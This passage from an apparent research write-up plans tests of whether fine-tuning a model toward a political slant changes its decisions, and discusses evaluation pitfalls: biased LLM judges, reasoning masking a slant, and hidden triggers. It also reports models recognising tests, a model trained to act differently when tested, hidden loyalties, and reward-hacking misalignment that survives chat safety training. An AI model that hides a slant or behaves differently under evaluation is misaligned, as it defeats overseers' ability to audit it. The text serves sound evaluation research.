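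A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Kaplan had judges rate how test-like his questions looked, and the average was 6 out of 7. Yet across his 30 questions about self-interest, the ones that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. He also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Training on 200 economics answers doesn't reward hiding a slant, so test recognition is probably a minor problem for the free-market model. But someone who installed a secret loyalty could also train the model to hide it, and Hua and colleagues (2025) have trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test.

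The testers can reduce the risk by building the folder from real, anonymised applications. Afterwards, they can show each copy its own transcripts and ask whether they came from a test. If the slant is much weaker in the scenarios that look most artificial, a null result is hard to trust. The comparison transcripts of real use should come from the same model, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that every judge rated text from one Claude model as more like real use than text from the other models.

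### Judges with their own leanings

The shortlist, the permit program and the agree-or-disagree questions need no judge, but the essays do. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three judges from different companies score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5. The judges agreed closely, yet on average they scored the balanced text as left of center, so agreement between judges doesn't show that they are neutral.

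The balanced text is 35 points from the left-leaning text but 78 from the right-leaning one. The judges' scale may be uneven, or the right-leaning text may have been more extreme. Subtracting the control's score can't correct for an uneven scale. If the judges exaggerate differences on the right, they would also exaggerate the shift in the right-slanted copies' essays, which would make the transfer ratio too small.

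Judges can also disagree with people. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judges correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of political stance, on replies chosen because the judges agreed on them least. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures bias in answers about international conflicts, used three sensible checks. A judge from another company scored the replies again, both judges rescored some of them with the countries' names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The testers should also remove any sign of which copy wrote an essay, including the filename, since *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges' scores can change with the author's label.

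Using a better model to classify the replies wouldn't make up for too few scenarios. In Kaplan's experiment, the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the models being tested.

### A slant that appears only in some conditions

Kaplan compared two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. One copy was trained on a set of answers, three quarters of them harmful, and the other on correct advice. With reasoning switched on, the first copy was only 1 point less aligned than the second on questions about self-interest, a difference within ±3 points. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points less aligned. About 256 tokens of reasoning, often unfinished, therefore hid most of the effect of the harmful training.

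One explanation Kaplan considers is that the training answers contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed how the model responds when it answers directly. The 200 economics answers also contain no reasoning. If the free-market model wrote its essays directly but reasoned before shortlisting, that difference alone might make the slant appear in its opinions and not its decisions. The test therefore has to run every task both with and without reasoning.

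The test should include both chat and agentic tasks, because a model can behave differently in each. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. The test should also vary the foundation's apparent politics, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers depend on who seems to be asking.

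A slant that moves the choice by 50 points in only one scenario in a hundred shifts the average by half a point, which would easily pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The testers should rerun any scenario in which the copies differ sharply, but no list of conditions is complete, and they would still miss a secret trigger that isn't in any of the scenarios.

### Results that would count against each view

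If narrow training gives a model a general outlook, the right-slanted copies should favour vouchers, private buses and auctions. That view would be hard to defend if their opinions moved by 30 points, on policing as well as taxes, and the positive controls moved too, but all three kinds of decision stayed within the margin. Graham and colleagues' findings about opinions would still hold, but the outlook would affect only what the model writes when someone asks for its views.

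If Röttger and colleagues' criticism of questionnaires applies to implanted preferences, a shift measured with forced-choice questions may shrink or reverse when testers reword the questions or ask for essays. A shift of about the same size in every format would be evidence that the criticism doesn't apply. The evidence would be stronger if the questionnaire also predicted decisions, so that among copies trained on the same answers with different seeds, those whose opinions shifted most also shifted most in their decisions. With 12 copies, the correlation between the two shifts would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could miss a moderate correlation.

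If the right-slanted copies reliably shifted towards vouchers and the left-slanted ones shifted away from them, that would contradict the claim that stated preferences and decisions are unconnected. Zhou and Ackerman measured effort, so it wouldn't contradict their result. To challenge that result, the testers would have to offer each copy a tax cut or a public housing scheme as a prize for good work. If the right-slanted copies wrote better for the tax cut and the left-slanted ones for public housing, an implanted preference would be acting as an incentive. Even a clear effect in both experiments wouldn't show whether the stated preference caused the decision or the training changed each separately.

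Betley and colleagues hold that a model's values influence its work and that the model mostly doesn't disclose this. They point out that a model with no measurable bias may not care which outcome occurs. That explanation would be less plausible here, because the opinion measures would have shown that training produced a strong stated preference. If the model's decisions still didn't change, that would count against the first claim, at least for implanted preferences. To test the second claim, the testers can sort the agent's notes and explanations into the categories that Betley and colleagues used: admitting a bias, mentioning that one is possible, not mentioning it, or denying it. The second claim would fail if the shortlists shifted and the notes usually admitted that the agent had chosen the voucher project because it preferred market solutions. In that case, the notes would alert the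 foundation to check the slanted shortlist.
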